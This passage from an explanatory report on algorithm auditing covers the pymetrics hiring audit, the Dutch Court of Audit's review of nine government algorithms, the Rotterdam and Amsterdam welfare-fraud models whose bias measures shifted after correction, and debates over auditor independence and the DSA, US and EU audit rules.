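The later study by Bommasani and colleagues found that some of pymetrics' models had an adverse impact on Black applicants. This doesn't contradict the audit, because the auditors confirmed that pymetrics correctly compared demographic groups among people in its test group, while the study compared them among the people who applied for each job.

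Suppose a model passes 50% of the white players and 45% of the Black players in the test group, a ratio of 0.90. A bank then uses the model for a graduate scheme, and most of the white applicants come from universities where the bank already recruits. They play like the bank's current staff, so 60% of them pass. If 45% of the Black applicants pass, as in the test group, the ratio falls to 0.75, even though nobody has changed the model or made a mistake in the code.

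Real applicants seem to have differed from the test group used to set the percentiles. A cut-off at the 50th percentile should pass about half of a group similar to the test group. In the records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, models recommended 58% of applicants on average at a cut-off of 0.5, and they describe the scores as percentiles. If a score of 0.5 corresponds to the 50th percentile, applicants as a whole scored higher than the test group. That alone does not show which racial groups gained.

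The auditors had recognized this risk. The test group contained only applicants to earlier clients who had answered an optional survey, and the auditors could not check directly whether these people resembled future applicants. A pymetrics study they reviewed, covering about 40,000 applicants to four clients, suggested that willingness to answer the survey did not differ much between groups. They also learned that the test group came from a pool of players in 191 countries, though a diverse pool does not necessarily match the applicants for one position.

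Chance probably explains less. With 2,000 people from each racial group in the test, a model with a true ratio of 0.75 would score 0.8 or higher only about 4% of the time. A pass by chance is more likely if the company tries many models and keeps one that passes. Clients could also choose their own cut-offs, and a model that passes at the 50th and 70th percentiles may fail at the 90th.

Pymetrics' main safeguard was its annual test of each model on real applicants. The company said it would withdraw any model that failed and train a new one. The auditors called this safeguard reasonable but had not examined it. Bommasani and colleagues' records cover four years, so pymetrics may have replaced some failing models during that time. Even so, the adverse impact in those records suggests that the safeguard was too slow or too weak to protect many applicants. In 2020, the auditors could have learned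 something about how well it worked by asking for the latest annual test results for each of the seven models, or for a list of models withdrawn after failing a test.

### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

Unlike the Northeastern team, a state audit office chooses what to examine and doesn't depend on the auditee for its fee. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The government had no such list of requirements, so the court had drawn one up in consultation with government organisations and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). That report also concluded that the government thought about algorithms mainly from its own point of view rather than that of citizens.

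The nine algorithms ranged from a simple program that finds the right address for a traffic fine to systems that help decide who gets housing benefit or who is medically fit to drive. The court chose them partly because they affected many people or carried a high risk of misuse, so the two-thirds failure rate is not an estimate for government algorithms in general.

Most of the failures were missing controls. The police did not check for bias in the system they used to forecast where and when crimes were likely. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs but could not verify for itself that the algorithm worked correctly. The office and the migration directorate had both outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with their suppliers who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to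 the algorithm and its data.

These findings show that the organisations could not have known whether the police system was biased or whether the passport software rejected more photographs of darker-skinned people. They do not establish that either problem existed. An auditor with query access might have measured the error rates for passport photographs, but would not have learned that the responsible office could not measure them. The finding about staff access also matters for drift, because an organisation that doesn't know who can alter a system can't be sure that this year's version is the one it tested last year.

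The court also pointed out that staff at the Social Insurance Bank had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse because the bank had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. After the audit, the minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings.

Examining every government AI system in depth, nine at a time, would take many years. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the audit office later surveyed government bodies and found 70 using AI. They had at least 206 systems in use for processing information and for regulation and compliance alone. Most government systems were in the "minimal risk" category, but the office warned that they could still threaten privacy.

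### Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The Court of Audit mostly checked whether controls existed. Journalists have gone further by testing the behaviour of two Dutch cities' models for detecting errors and fraud in welfare claims.

Reporters investigating Rotterdam's model spent most of their effort getting access. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), they sent information requests to governments across Europe and spent nearly two years collecting what they needed. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model, after a year of negotiation. The reporters got the training data by luck, because officials sent them charts without realising that the charts' source code contained the data. The Pulitzer Center says that the code, model and training data together allowed the reporters to prove ethnic and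 gender discrimination. This was six years after the city started using the model.

Amsterdam was more open and complied at once when Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that also worked on the Rotterdam case, asked for documents and code in early 2023. The city's model used 15 facts about each welfare applicant to calculate a risk score, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city had left sex and ethnicity out of the model and tested it for bias before relying on it.

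For the tests, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff then reviewed the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The first version of the model gave these results:

| Measure | Not Dutch citizens | Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people whose applications were in order | 43.9% | 25.9% |
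| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harder on Dutch citizens by the last measure and harder on everyone else by the others. The measures give different results because, in these data, reviewers thought about 60% of the applications from people without Dutch citizenship deserved investigation, compared with 47% of those from Dutch citizens. Those judgements might be biased, and the city admitted they were partly subjective. It chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

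The city retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among applications that had been in order, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western ones. Afterwards the two rates were almost the same, but the gap between full-time parents and other people had grown.

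The city then used the new model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also led to more investigations but did not find problems much more efficiently than staff had before. The city abandoned the project in November.

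Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas staff had normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients, so the cut-off was probably too low for real use. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer people, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias reversed. As with pymetrics, a correction that worked on one set of people did not work on the next. Amsterdam found this out within months because it kept measuring after it put the model into use.

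European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests and city staff ran them. The staff returned totals for eight demographic characteristics in three datasets, before and after the correction. The journalists had to trust these figures. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some new figures differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. A future auditor could reduce this reliance on trust by watching staff run the tests and having the city freeze and hash each dataset beforehand.

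The two cities' cases also suggest that organisations are more willing to let auditors in when they have taken care over fairness. Amsterdam had taken great care and had little to hide, while Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency said the same about its system. Published audits based on voluntary access therefore probably make the field look better than it is.

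### What auditors say about working inside companies

Access to files is often less useful than it sounds. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. He thinks auditors most need access to people. The pymetrics audit partly supports this, since the auditors relied on staff to show them how the notebooks fitted into the company's work.

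Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. The Northeastern team could test the code but had no psychologist to judge the games, so it did not establish whether they measured anything useful.

Auditors who work closely with a company's staff risk losing their independence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful models. They would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who now runs a consultancy, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo objected that evaluators who share an office and go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

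Another concern is what the company could remove from a report. Amodei would let Anthropic black out information that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right defeats the purpose of the audit. That goes too far, because few companies would show an auditor their code without some protection for it. The pymetrics contract listed in advance what was confidential (source code, data and internal manuals) and left the auditors free to publish everything else, so readers could at least tell what kind of information was missing.

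### Who chooses, pays and approves the auditor

In most audits required by law, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act has rules meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest in its yearly audits of the largest platforms. Cen and Alur note that the same auditor may not serve for more than ten consecutive years. A platform that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

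Under Article 37 of the Act, the fee also may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the auditor could not examine something or reach an opinion, the auditor must explain why in the report.

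These opinions concern the platform's legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates. A positive opinion on that duty means the platform assessed its risks as the law requires. It does not measure whether, for instance, the platform shows job advertisements to men and women equally.

AI auditing mostly lacks the oversight that financial auditing has. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers the auditors of listed companies and holds them to common standards. No comparable body decides who may call themselves an AI auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises a White House agreement with AI companies on these grounds. The companies promised in September to have outsiders assess their safeguards. The agreement does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could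 keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. The criticism is still fair, because under this agreement a firm could assess safeguards it helped a company to design, and readers of its favourable report might never know about that earlier work.

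*California creates independent AI auditors* (Belsky, 2026) reported in October on AB 1405 and SB 813, two bills central to California's effort to create independent oversight of AI systems used in workplaces. According to its headline, it was still unclear who would oversee the auditors. Illinois passed a law in July that will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That law is aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models, so it would not cover a small vendor of hiring software.

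The EU's AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. Providers must show that these tools meet requirements on data, transparency, human oversight and other matters before selling them, and again after a substantial change. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, an outside auditor may not be involved, since Cen and Alur note that the provider can carry out the assessment itself in some cases, depending on whether official technical standards exist.
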